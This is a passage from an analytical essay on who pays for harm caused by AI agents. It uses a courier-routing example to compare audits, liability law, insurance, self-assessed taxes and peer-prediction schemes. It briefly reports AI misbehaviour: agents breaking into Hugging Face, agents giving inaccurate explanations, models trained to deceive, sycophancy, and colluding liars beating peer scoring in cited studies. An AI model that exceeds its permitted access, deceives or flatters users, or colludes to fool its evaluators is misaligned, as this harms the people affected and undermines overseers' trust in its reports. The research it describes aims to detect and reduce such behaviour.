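The customer has little reason to pay for that, and if the courier pays, it will look for a lenient evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did. A city or a platform could instead charge every courier a small fee, assign inspectors by lottery and pay them from the pooled fees. Inspecting 10 per cent of the electric declarations at 3 each would cost 0.30 per declaration, and repeating a fifth of the inspections to keep the inspectors honest would add 0.06. The total of 0.36 is noticeable but bearable for a delivery that earns the courier only a few units. However, nobody has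 the power to collect the fee in an open market where agents can trade elsewhere.

An auditor also needs records that link an agent's decision to a particular trip. Sun and colleagues looked for such links in the ratings of the first 10,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registry on Ethereum. They could retrieve and read 219 of the documents behind the ratings, and found no task identified in any of the places they searched. They could confirm that 198 retrieved files hadn't changed since the rating, but this doesn't show which job was rated or whether the agent did it. An auditor would need the courier's own records to connect a van with the agent that planned its route, and the courier would have to be required to keep them.

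With all of this in place, an inspector could establish that a diesel van drove down the street and how much it emitted. The charge of 8 still has to come from an estimate outside the audit, just as the auditors in Gujarat measured the concentration of pollutants and the regulator decided what to do about it.

Existing audit laws don't provide much of this. Recent legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 addresses frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A courier that only uses such a model to plan its routes isn't a frontier developer, so these laws wouldn't cover its individual trips. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) comes closer to the households' problem because it requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society and to undergo an independent audit every year. It bars auditors from charging fees that depend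 on the result and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

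## Liability and insurance

A household harmed by fumes from a courier's van can sue the courier without having a contract with it or waiting for an audit law. Anyone who suffers harm can sue, whereas ratings and warrants depend on a buyer complaining. The court decides afterwards who caused the harm and how large it was, so nobody has to set a price on it in advance.

### Strict liability and negligence

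Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires.

Suppose a court always holds the courier liable and sets damages equal to the harm. Driving through the street then costs the courier 8, so it makes the same choices as it would under a tax of 8. But while a tax authority has to know the harm in advance, under liability only the courier has to estimate it beforehand. The courier has good reason to estimate accurately because it will pay for the actual harm whatever it guessed. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't need to know what the detour costs.

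Under a negligence rule, the court needs to know what the detour would have cost, because it can call the trip careless only if the detour would have cost less than the harm. To avoid liability, a courier that could take the detour for 6 will claim that it costs 9.

Negligence also leaves some harm unpaid. In the earlier example, bonds gave the courier too little reason to fit a filter costing 1 per trip. Suppose the road has no detour and the filter lowers the chance of an asthma attack, which does harm of 10,000, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. Each trip with a filter still causes an average harm of 10, so a trip that earns the courier 7 isn't worth making. The courier won't make it under strict liability, but under negligence a courier with a filter has taken enough care, owes nothing and makes the trip. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that negligence has this weakness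 for risky activities in general.

Both rules rely on the court to measure the harm, and households that sue are as tempted to exaggerate as households that bargain. Few people would hire a lawyer over a harm of 0.4 from a single trip, but a joint claim by all 20 households for a year of daily trips would total 2,920 and be more worth pursuing.

### Couriers that escape and couriers that can't pay

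The households often won't know whose van it was. Suppose only one trip in four ends in a judgment against the courier. Damages of 8 then cost it an average of 2 per trip, which is less than the 6 it would spend on the detour, so it drives through. Multiplying the damages by four, to 32, brings the average back to 8, and the courier takes the detour.

The multiplier has to match the injurer's chance of escaping payment. A large courier with its name painted on every van may have to pay for the harm from nearly all its trips, and damages of 32 would then make it take detours costing up to four times the harm they prevent. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but they generally do so to punish outrageous behaviour, not to make up for cases where the injurer escaped payment.

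A multiplier also fails against a courier that can't pay. A firm with assets of 20 loses 20 whether the judgment is for 32 or 3,200, so it expects to lose 5 per trip and still drives through. It would need assets of 24 before any award could deter it. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it can't fully pay what a court might order. The problem may get worse with AI agents, because an owner can set up a separate company with almost no assets for each agent.

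Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that the chance of escaping liability and a lack of assets affect prevention differently. The chance of escape reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, while a lack of assets removes only the part of a judgment that exceeds what the injurer owns. Raising damages makes up for the chance of escape, but it also makes more judgments exceed the injurer's assets. The firm with assets of 20 could have paid damages of 8 in full, but not the increased amount.

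Injurers with few assets also take too little care. In the filter example, if courts always catch the courier, the amount the courier saves by using a filter depends on how much it has to lose.

| Courier's assets | Average saving from filter, strict liability | Average saving from filter, negligence | Does it pay 1 for the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.6 | no |
| 800 | 0.8 | 1.6 | only under negligence |
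| 2,000 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | yes |

The filter halves the courier's risk of paying under strict liability and removes that risk under negligence. Shavell proves that negligence therefore induces proper care at a lower level of assets. His model treats care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* considers care that costs money and finds more of it under strict liability. The ranking in the table may therefore not hold for choices more complicated than one cheap filter.

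### Evidence in the courier's hands

Liability gives the courier a reason to cause less harm, but also to leave less proof. Suppose a household notes the number plate and sues after half of all trips. It wins every case if it has the agent's log of which van went where, but only half of them without it. Without the log, the overall chance that the household sues and wins after a trip is therefore one in four.

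If the courier keeps its logs, damages of 16 make a trip cost it 8 on average. If it deletes them, the average falls to 4, and driving through becomes profitable again. The court could double the damages again to 32, but that wouldn't help against a firm with assets of 20. It could instead presume that a missing log would have supported the household.

| What the court does | Chance that the courier pays | Damages | Average cost to a rich courier | Average cost to a courier with assets of 20 |
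|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the missing log | 1 in 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores it but quadruples damages | 1 in 4 | 32 | 8 | 5 |
| Counts it against the courier and doubles damages | 1 in 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The presumption deters the poorer courier, which the larger award couldn't do. It works only if the courier had a duty to keep the log, because otherwise an empty file isn't evidence against it. The courier should still be able to show that a server really failed. The household should first have to produce some evidence, such as a photograph of the van. Otherwise people could sue any courier known to have lost its files.

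What AI agents do should be easier to document than what human drivers do. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that developers can make agents record their actions automatically, and discusses proposals for agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs. A record of the van and its route would be more useful to the households than the agent's own explanation, which may be inaccurate.

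A courier that can't delete the log might falsify it. Suppose the courier wins the case with a forged log unless somebody exposes the forgery, which happens half the time. Once the household has sued, an honest log costs the courier 16, while a forged one costs, on average, half of 16 plus half of any extra penalty. Honesty is therefore cheaper only if the penalty for forgery is more than 16. The firm with assets of 20 would have only 4 left for the penalty after paying the 16, so it will forge. Shavell suggests criminal punishment for people who have too little money to lose, though he adds that it is expensive for society. The threat of prison can deter a manager from ordering the forgery, although it has no effect on software.

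The outcome of a Florida trial depended partly on missing records. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing by a parked car. Tesla said it didn't have important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

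American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to keep them from the other side. A company that wipes its logs every night, before any dispute is foreseeable, usually faces little risk from this rule.

### Dividing the bill

Four parties were involved in the van's trip. The customer (the user) ordered the parcel, the courier (the deployer) used the agent, a provider sold the agent to the courier, and a developer trained the agent's AI model. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem" and looks for help in agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others.

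His main source is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under it, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongdoing if the principal authorised or later approved the conduct, or was careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent. A comparable rule for AI could hold liable both the courier that told its agent to save money at any cost and the provider that sold the agent without testing it.

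Kolt doesn't want to apply agency law to software directly, partly because a principal's liability traditionally depends on how much control it has over the agent. Companies could then escape liability by giving their agents more freedom and watching them less. He has similar doubts about limiting liability to foreseeable harm, because AI agents are so unpredictable. Such a limit would also discourage testing, since a provider that never looks for dangerous behaviour can more easily claim that it didn't foresee any.

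He proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Suppose a provider could spend 500 once to make its agent avoid residential streets, while 1,000 couriers would each have to spend 5 for the same result. Holding the provider liable is cheaper, because prevention then costs 500 instead of 5,000. If only the courier knows which of its vans run on diesel, liability should give the courier a reason to enter that information correctly. The customer knows little and can change little. The developer may have the most money, but making it pay for harm from every courier's routes would do little good if it can't see the routes, and might lead it to refuse small customers.

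The law can also let the victim collect from any of several responsible parties, which then divide the cost among themselves. If the courier has assets of 20, the award is 32 and the provider has to pay the remaining 12, the average cost per trip is 3 for the provider and 5 for the courier. The provider can pass on its 3 as a fee for routes through the street. Driving through then costs the courier 8, so it takes the detour. This works only if the provider can see the route. Otherwise, it will spread the cost over all its customers and the street will be no cleaner.

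Legal scholars disagree about how far agency law can apply to AI agents. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that the analogy is hard to sustain when several layers of companies control the same agent, each with preferences that may conflict with the user's. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, also thinks that current agency law can't deal with the hidden parties behind an agent, but wants to adapt it rather than abandon it. Desai (2026) contends that the way software already divides work between users' machines and companies' servers may constrain agents better than rules made for humans. This division could stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but it wouldn't help the households if the instructions were to take the cheapest route.

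None of these proposals helps when there is no identifiable defendant. A law article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail for agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help if it had no assets and nobody to represent it. The article looks to the rules for ships, aircraft and drones for an alternative. Compulsory registration of that kind would give the households someone to sue.

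### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes software that runs in the cloud. The directive applies to products first sold or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026.

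The Directive lets anyone who suffers personal injury or property damage claim compensation, including bystanders who never bought the product, but it covers only certain kinds of harm.

| Harm from a defective agent | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, including earnings lost because of it | Yes |
| Damage to a family's parked car | Yes |
| Destroyed family photographs on a computer | Yes |
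| Dislike of the fumes, with no injury | No |
| Lost sales in a shop on the street, with no injury or damage | No |
| Damage to a company's property or data | No |

The agent must also be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A route planner that ignored a ban on diesel vans might well be defective, but one that correctly found the cheapest legal route probably wouldn't be, even if it caused harm of 8 on every trip. The Directive is therefore much better suited to malfunctions than to the harm that ordinary trips cause on the street.

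It makes several companies liable at once. The household could claim from the agent's provider, from the maker of a defective component such as the AI model, or from the importer if the provider is outside the EU. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. A courier that only uses the agent isn't liable under these rules, but one that built the agent for itself is. No contract can take away the victim's claim. However, manufacturers avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may be important for unpredictable agents.

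The Directive's evidence rules come close to the presumption in the worked example. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, for instance because the technology is complex. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

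But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a provider that never kept logs has none to disclose. The lack of logs might still help the household to show excessive difficulties. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep logs, but an ordinary parcel-routing agent probably isn't high-risk.

Germany has gone further by letting courts order outsiders to a case to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A household suing the provider could therefore demand the courier's records. The courier could face penalties for refusing, but the court wouldn't presume from its refusal that the provider's product was defective.

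National laws will differ in other ways. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland and Sweden plan to drop the word "excessive", which would make the presumptions easier to use, and that Finland won't allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws by September. Germany followed in October, but Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

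Victims can still bring claims under other national laws, such as those on negligence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. A centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. The Act sets safety duties but doesn't give people like the households a right to damages.

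In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even if the new product rules had been in force, Hugging Face would have had no claim under them for the break-in, because they cover only damage suffered by natural persons. One Green member wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products.

Users also cannot recover purely financial losses under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), which notes this exclusion, reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would have to bear any losses themselves.

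### California and the first cases

California's general negligence rule, which dates from 1872, makes people pay for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. AB 316, a state law that took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the excuse that worries Kolt. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or share the blame with others, so the household has to prove much of its case. It also isn't settled when software counts as a product under the state's strict liability rules.

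American states can punish false statements without proof that anyone was injured. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas filed a similar case nine days later. The courts haven't decided these claims. In a case unrelated to AI agents, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over deceptive statements about privacy and other matters, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. Penalties of this size could deter a provider from lying to the public about its agents but are much less suited to a courier's false report about one trip.

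Earlier cases about automated systems mostly concern people who dealt with the system directly. In 2020, Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. Since the program knew nothing, the judges asked what its programmer had known. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a total of about 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Neither system was an AI agent of the kind that now buys and negotiates, but both decisions focused on the person or company behind the software. The Florida verdict is closer to the households' situation because the woman who died was a bystander.

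### What insurance can add

Insurance would let a judgment-proof courier pay for large harm, but the courier has little reason to buy it, because part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. Many legal systems therefore require motorists to carry liability insurance, and they could require the same of the owners of AI agents.

The premium then puts a price on risk. In the asthma example, full cover costs 20 per trip without a filter and 10 with one, before the insurer's expenses. If the insurer can check the filter, even a courier with assets of only 300 will spend 1 on the filter to save 10 on the premium. An insurer might likewise offer a discount to a firm that lets it read the agent's logs, limits the agent's spending or uses a model that has passed certain tests.

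An insurer that can't see the filter has to charge the same premium with or without it. A fully insured courier then gains nothing by fitting one, so it leaves the filter out and the premium settles at 20. Economists call this moral hazard. Without insurance, a courier with assets of 2,000 would have fitted the filter to protect them. Compulsory insurance would therefore double the child's risk of an attack, though the family would receive 10,000 after an attack instead of 2,000. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that an insurance requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

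The insurer could make the courier pay the first 2,000 of any claim. A filter would then save the courier 2 per trip, so the courier would fit one, but a courier with assets of 800 still wouldn't. The law could also require every courier to hold a minimum amount of assets. In an earlier paper, Shavell objects that this would exclude firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for a rare disaster.

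Insurance doesn't make up for the chance that a courier escapes liability, because premiums reflect expected claims, not harm. If only one trip in four leads to damages of 8, the premium for driving through the street is 2, and the courier still drives. Raising damages to 32 would raise the premium to 8. But California doesn't let insurance pay punitive damages, and a court might treat the extra 24 as punitive. A courier that started with 20 would then pay 2 for insurance and risk losing its remaining 18 to punitive damages. Its average cost would be 6.5, just enough to make it take the detour.

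The insurer also has to know the risks well enough to set a premium. If it watches a new routing agent for 1,000 trips, it should expect one accident if the accident rate is 0.1 per cent and two if the rate is 0.2 per cent. But at the lower rate there is about a 26 per cent chance of at least two accidents, and at the higher rate there is about a 41 per cent chance of no more than one. The insurer needs tens of thousands of trips to tell the two rates apart reliably, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

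Agents that share a model are also harder to insure, because they can all fail at once. If 10,000 couriers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000, an insurer can expect about ten claims, worth 100,000 in total. If they all use the same model and fail together, the expected total is still 100,000, but the insurer may owe 100 million at once.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold policies since 2018 that pay when an AI system performs worse than promised. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has worked with insurers at Lloyd's of London to cover legal claims against firms whose AI tools fail. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard and links its insurance to the result. Of the three, this arrangement comes closest to using the insurer as a monitor,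 but it will take years to collect enough loss data to show whether certified agents cause less harm.

Insurance that pays only when a system performs worse than promised doesn't help the households if the agent finds the cheapest route as promised. Their best chance of a payout is the courier's general liability policy, the ordinary business insurance that pays for injuries to strangers. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for some of its policies for professionals and company directors.

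Europe's new product rules don't require manufacturers to insure themselves. In Germany, the trade publication AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned that the new liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing policies. The German parliament has asked the government to consider a privately financed compensation fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. A fund could pay the family of the child with asthma even if the provider had gone bankrupt. But it would give providers no reason to make their agents safer unless riskier providers had to pay more into it.

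## Reports that cannot be checked afterwards

A compensation fund can pay for an asthma attack because a doctor can confirm it, but no doctor can confirm whether the noise and fumes of a passing van bother a household by 0.4 or 0.6. As with bonds, no penalty is large enough to deter a lie that nobody can expose. An authority could punish suspiciously high claims, but it would punish households that really are sensitive as often as those that pretend to be, so the penalty would give nobody a reason to be honest.

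Self-assessed prices and peer prediction try to make honesty profitable without having to catch liars. With self-assessed prices, owners must pay tax on the value they state and sell at that value if someone offers it. Peer prediction pays people for a report according to how it compares with other people's reports. Both methods borrow from classical mechanism design the idea that the right payment rule can make the truth the most profitable thing to say, but each gives up part of what VCG offers. VCG calculates a household's bill without using that household's own report, whereas an owner's tax is calculated directly from the price they state. Most forms of peer prediction reward honesty only if other people are honest too.

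### Prices that owners set for themselves

In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed taxing owners on the value they declare for their property and requiring them to sell at that price. An owner who declares too low a price may lose the property to a buyer, and one who declares too high a price pays too much tax. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) would extend this to most kinds of property, at a tax rate of probably 5 to 10 per cent a year, to stop owners from holding out for excessive prices.

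The two pressures balance at the true value only under a particular condition. Suppose an owner values something at w and declares a price p, and the tax rate is τ. A buyer comes along whose own valuation the owner doesn't know. F(p) is the probability that this valuation is below p, so the chance of a sale is 1 − F(p). The owner can expect

p × (1 − F(p)) + w × F(p) − τ × p,

which is the income from a sale, plus the value of keeping the property if there is no sale, minus the tax. The same sum can be written as

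(1 − τ) × w + (p − w) × (1 − F(p) − τ).

Only the second part depends on the declared price, and it is zero if the owner declares the true value, w. Suppose the tax rate is 1 − F(w), the chance of a sale at that price. If the owner declares more than w, the first bracket of the second part is positive and the other is negative, because a higher price makes a sale less likely. If the owner declares less than w, the signs swap. The owner loses in both cases, so it is best to declare w. If the tax rate is lower than 1 − F(w), a price slightly above w makes both brackets positive, so the owner gains by overstating. If the tax rate is higher, a price slightly below w makes both brackets negative, so their product is positive and the owner gains by understating.

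Weyl and Zhang (2016) prove this result in *Ownership of the Means of Production* and explain it in terms of trade. The owner sells the property with probability 1 − F(p) and in effect buys back a share τ of it from the government, both at the declared price. The owner therefore wants a high price when the probability of sale is greater than τ and a low price when it is less.

The right tax rate therefore differs from owner to owner. In the following example, the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 10.

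| True value | Chance of a sale at that value | Price declared without tax | Price declared at 40% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 60% | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 40% | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 20% | 9 | 7 |

Under a tax of 40 per cent, only the owner whose value is 6 reports it honestly. To set the rate at which each owner would report honestly, the government would already have to know the values it is asking for.

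Weyl and Zhang accept that no single tax rate works for everyone. They don't aim for full honesty even on average, because the tax discourages owners from improving their property. At a tax rate of τ, an owner keeps only a share 1 − τ of the value an improvement adds. They suggest a rate of about half the rate at which similar property changes hands. In their simulations this is around 2.5 per cent a year, which raises the value people get from the property by about 4 per cent but leaves declared prices above true values. The largest recent trial they know of was in Taiwan, where only the government could force a sale.

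### Wealth and attachment

A homeowner may refuse to sell a house for less than 1 million but be unable to pay tax on that amount. At 7 per cent a year, the bill would be 70,000. An owner who can afford only 21,000 can declare no more than 300,000, and anyone who pays that price can force them to sell and leave. A review of Posner and Weyl's later book *Radical Markets*, published by the Cato Institute, calls the duty to sell "horrific". It adds that most property has close substitutes, so owners have less power to hold out than the proposal assumes.

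Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) objects that people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the tax holds them to the lower figure. Krier also recognises this tendency, which psychologists call the endowment effect, but leaves open whether an agent should correct for it or represent it faithfully.

Both problems would arise on the street. Suppose the 20 households own the right to clean air. For each trip that a courier considers, every household declares a price and pays tax on it, and the van may drive through if the courier pays all 20 prices. On each trip, the detour is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 16. If every household declares its true harm of 0.4, the total is 8, which the courier is willing to pay half the time. The honest tax rate is therefore 50 per cent.

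Each household then pays 0.2 in tax for every trip the courier considers and receives 0.4 from the courier for half of them. On average, this income only covers the tax, so the household gets nothing for the fumes. This happens whenever the tax makes an owner honest, because the tax rate then equals the chance of a sale. The courier still pays for the harm, but the money ends up with the government.

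A household with an asthmatic child may suffer harm of 2.4 per trip. If the others declare 0.4 each, it does best to declare only 1.4, because the tax rate is too high for a household whose price makes a sale less likely. The declared total is then 9, although the true harm is 10, and a courier with a detour costing 9.5 drives through when it should take the detour. If a household declares no price, perhaps because it has no agent, the total leaves out its harm entirely.

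Self-assessment suits the courier better. Weyl and Zhang recommend it for licences to use public resources, such as fisheries and radio frequencies. A city could license use of the street the same way. A courier would declare what its licence was worth, pay tax on that amount and lose the licence to any rival that offered more. Couriers are unlikely to be attached to a licence, and the declared prices would show roughly how much they save by avoiding the detour. The city would still need to find out how much harm the households suffer.

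### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with owners who hold out for absurd prices. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer accepts, every owner receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that owners will be honest because an exaggerated minimum can make the deal fail, while "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

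Whether this is true depends on how the club sets the clearing price, which Krier doesn't specify. Suppose three owners have minimums of 1, 2 and 3, and a developer would pay up to 12 for all three properties. The lowest common price that satisfies everyone is the highest stated minimum. If the owners are honest, each receives 3 and the developer pays 9. If the third owner claims a minimum of 4, the developer pays 12 and each owner receives 4, so the third owner gains 1 by padding.

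She may not know the developer's limit, but she has little reason to worry about it. An honest report would get her exactly her minimum, so she loses nothing if her exaggeration prevents the deal, and the other two owners bear that risk.

Krier's claim therefore needs a payment rule that doesn't depend on the owner's own report. The club could agree in advance to split any offer equally, so that each owner either accepts or refuses 4. Nobody could then raise their own payment by lying. But if the third owner's minimum were 5, she would refuse, and the deal would fail even though it was worth 12 to the developer and the owners' minimums totalled only 8. With the original minimums of 1, 2 and 3, VCG would pay each owner 12 minus the other two owners' minimums, or 7, 8 and 9. The total of 24 is twice what the developer can pay, so an outsider would have to provide the other 12.

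Krier would also charge a fee, in the form of a self-assessed tax, to people who habitually overstate their prices. In the example, if the third owner claims 4, she pays the fee on the extra 1 and gains 1 if the deal still goes through. The fee deters her only if its rate is higher than the chance that the deal goes through. If she knows the developer's limit, no rate below 100 per cent is enough. The fee also gives the first owner a reason to claim a minimum of 0, since he then avoids the fee and still earns 3.

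A common price also works badly for the street, even if everyone is honest. If one household suffers harm of 2.4 and the other 19 suffer 0.4 each, the club asks the courier for 20 × 2.4 = 48 for a trip that does total harm of 10.

### Comparing one report with another

People's private experiences are often related, so one person's experience is evidence about another's. Peer prediction relies on this and doesn't require anyone to buy or sell.

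Suppose the vans wake 80 per cent of the households on a loud night and 20 per cent on a quiet night. Loud and quiet nights are equally common, and nobody outside a house can tell whether its residents woke. A household that woke thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the night was loud, so it puts the chance that any given neighbour woke at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. A household that slept through puts that chance at 32 per cent.

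Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2005) used this difference in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. An operator who knows the percentages turns each household's report into a forecast of a randomly chosen neighbour's report, then pays the household according to the forecast's accuracy. One suitable payment is 1 minus the squared error. A household that woke faces the following choice if its neighbours are honest.

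| Its report | Forecast that the neighbour reports waking | Payment if the neighbour reports waking | Payment if the neighbour reports sleeping | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woke | 68% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Slept | 32% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The household earns 0.13 more by reporting honestly than by lying. If lying would bring it 0.4 from another source, the operator has to make these payments a little more than three times as large.

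The households can earn more than they would by reporting honestly if they all ignore what happened and report waking every night. Every forecast is then nearly right, and each household earns 0.90. No household gains by switching to the truth, because one that reports sleeping earns only 0.54. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium.

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes the need for an operator who knows the percentages. Each household says whether it woke and also predicts what share of households will say so. Part of its payment, the information score, is

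ln(actual share giving its answer ÷ average prediction of that share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns money if it is more common than people predicted. The other part, the prediction score, penalises inaccurate predictions. On a loud night in a large neighbourhood, the information scores are as follows.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
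| Woke | 80% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Slept | 20% | 37% | −0.62 |

Those who slept underestimate how many others woke, so "woke" is more common than predicted. On a quiet night the scores are reversed. A household that woke is fairly confident that the night was loud, so it expects an information score of 0.13 for telling the truth and −0.43 for lying. The truth serum can therefore reward an honest minority, unlike a payment for agreeing with the majority.

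Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that if everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, each person scores zero. If the answer and prediction scores have equal weight, an honest group's payments also add up to zero, so the uninformative equilibrium no longer pays the group more than honesty, but the same amount. The guarantee of honesty also requires a large group, and 20 households may be too few.

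Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used several similar questions to avoid rewarding empty agreement. Their method rewards two people for agreeing on the same question and deducts the rate at which their answers to different questions agree. Two honest households agree about the same night 68 per cent of the time, but one household's answer for Monday matches the other's for Thursday only 50 per cent of the time. Their average score is therefore 0.68 minus 0.50, or 0.18. If both always report waking, both rates are 100 per cent and they score zero.

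None of these remedies rules out one false pattern, in which every household reports the opposite of the truth. Those answers are related to each other in exactly the same way as honest ones, so they earn the same score. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that payments alone can't separate the two patterns in their setting, and they rely on the respondents starting out mostly honest.

### Tests on language models

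Researchers have recently used peer prediction to judge and train AI models where correct answers are unavailable or expensive. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate expert model predict another model's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

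The method was much less reliable at picking out a lie in an individual case. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using the same six models as participants and experts. The honest version scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the pairing. Weak experts often did better than strong ones, perhaps because an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely more on the answer it is given. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

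Honest models outscore liars only when enough of the group is honest. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the liars scored higher once two of the four were lying. With a smaller expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were lying, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion.

Mytsyk and colleagues tested the truth serum on sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to please the user. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The truth serum then scored each answer against the other 63, and training reinforced the answers with high scores. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user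 fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

They also trained the model with other rewards. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers that change under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Known correct answers | −18 | +17 |
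| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |

Peer Truth Serum requires no predictions and gives a higher reward for agreeing on a rare answer. It worked about as well as the full truth serum. The robust version has the strongest theoretical guarantee for small groups, but it made the model more sycophantic, though not by a clear margin. Using only the prediction score, which doesn't depend on the answer, still produced most of the improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. In theory, respondents improve because they work out which answer will earn the highest reward, but this result suggests that the model improved for some other reason.

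The result didn't carry over well to other models either. Of the four others tested, three showed little change on the same questions, although one was rarely sycophantic to begin with. Each training run was done only once. Training on correct answers with made-up user opinions reduced the share of changed answers to 1 per cent with about an eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where correct answers are hard to get.

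Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used peer scores without retraining any model. Three AI judges with about 7 billion parameters each labelled another model's answers as right or wrong, then adjusted their labels over ten rounds to increase their scores. For each pair of judges, the score starts from

(both say right × both say wrong) − (only the first says right × only the second says right),

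where each term counts a batch of questions. This is zero if either judge always gives the same label. The payment multiplies the results from two separate batches, so that it never punishes honest judges on average.

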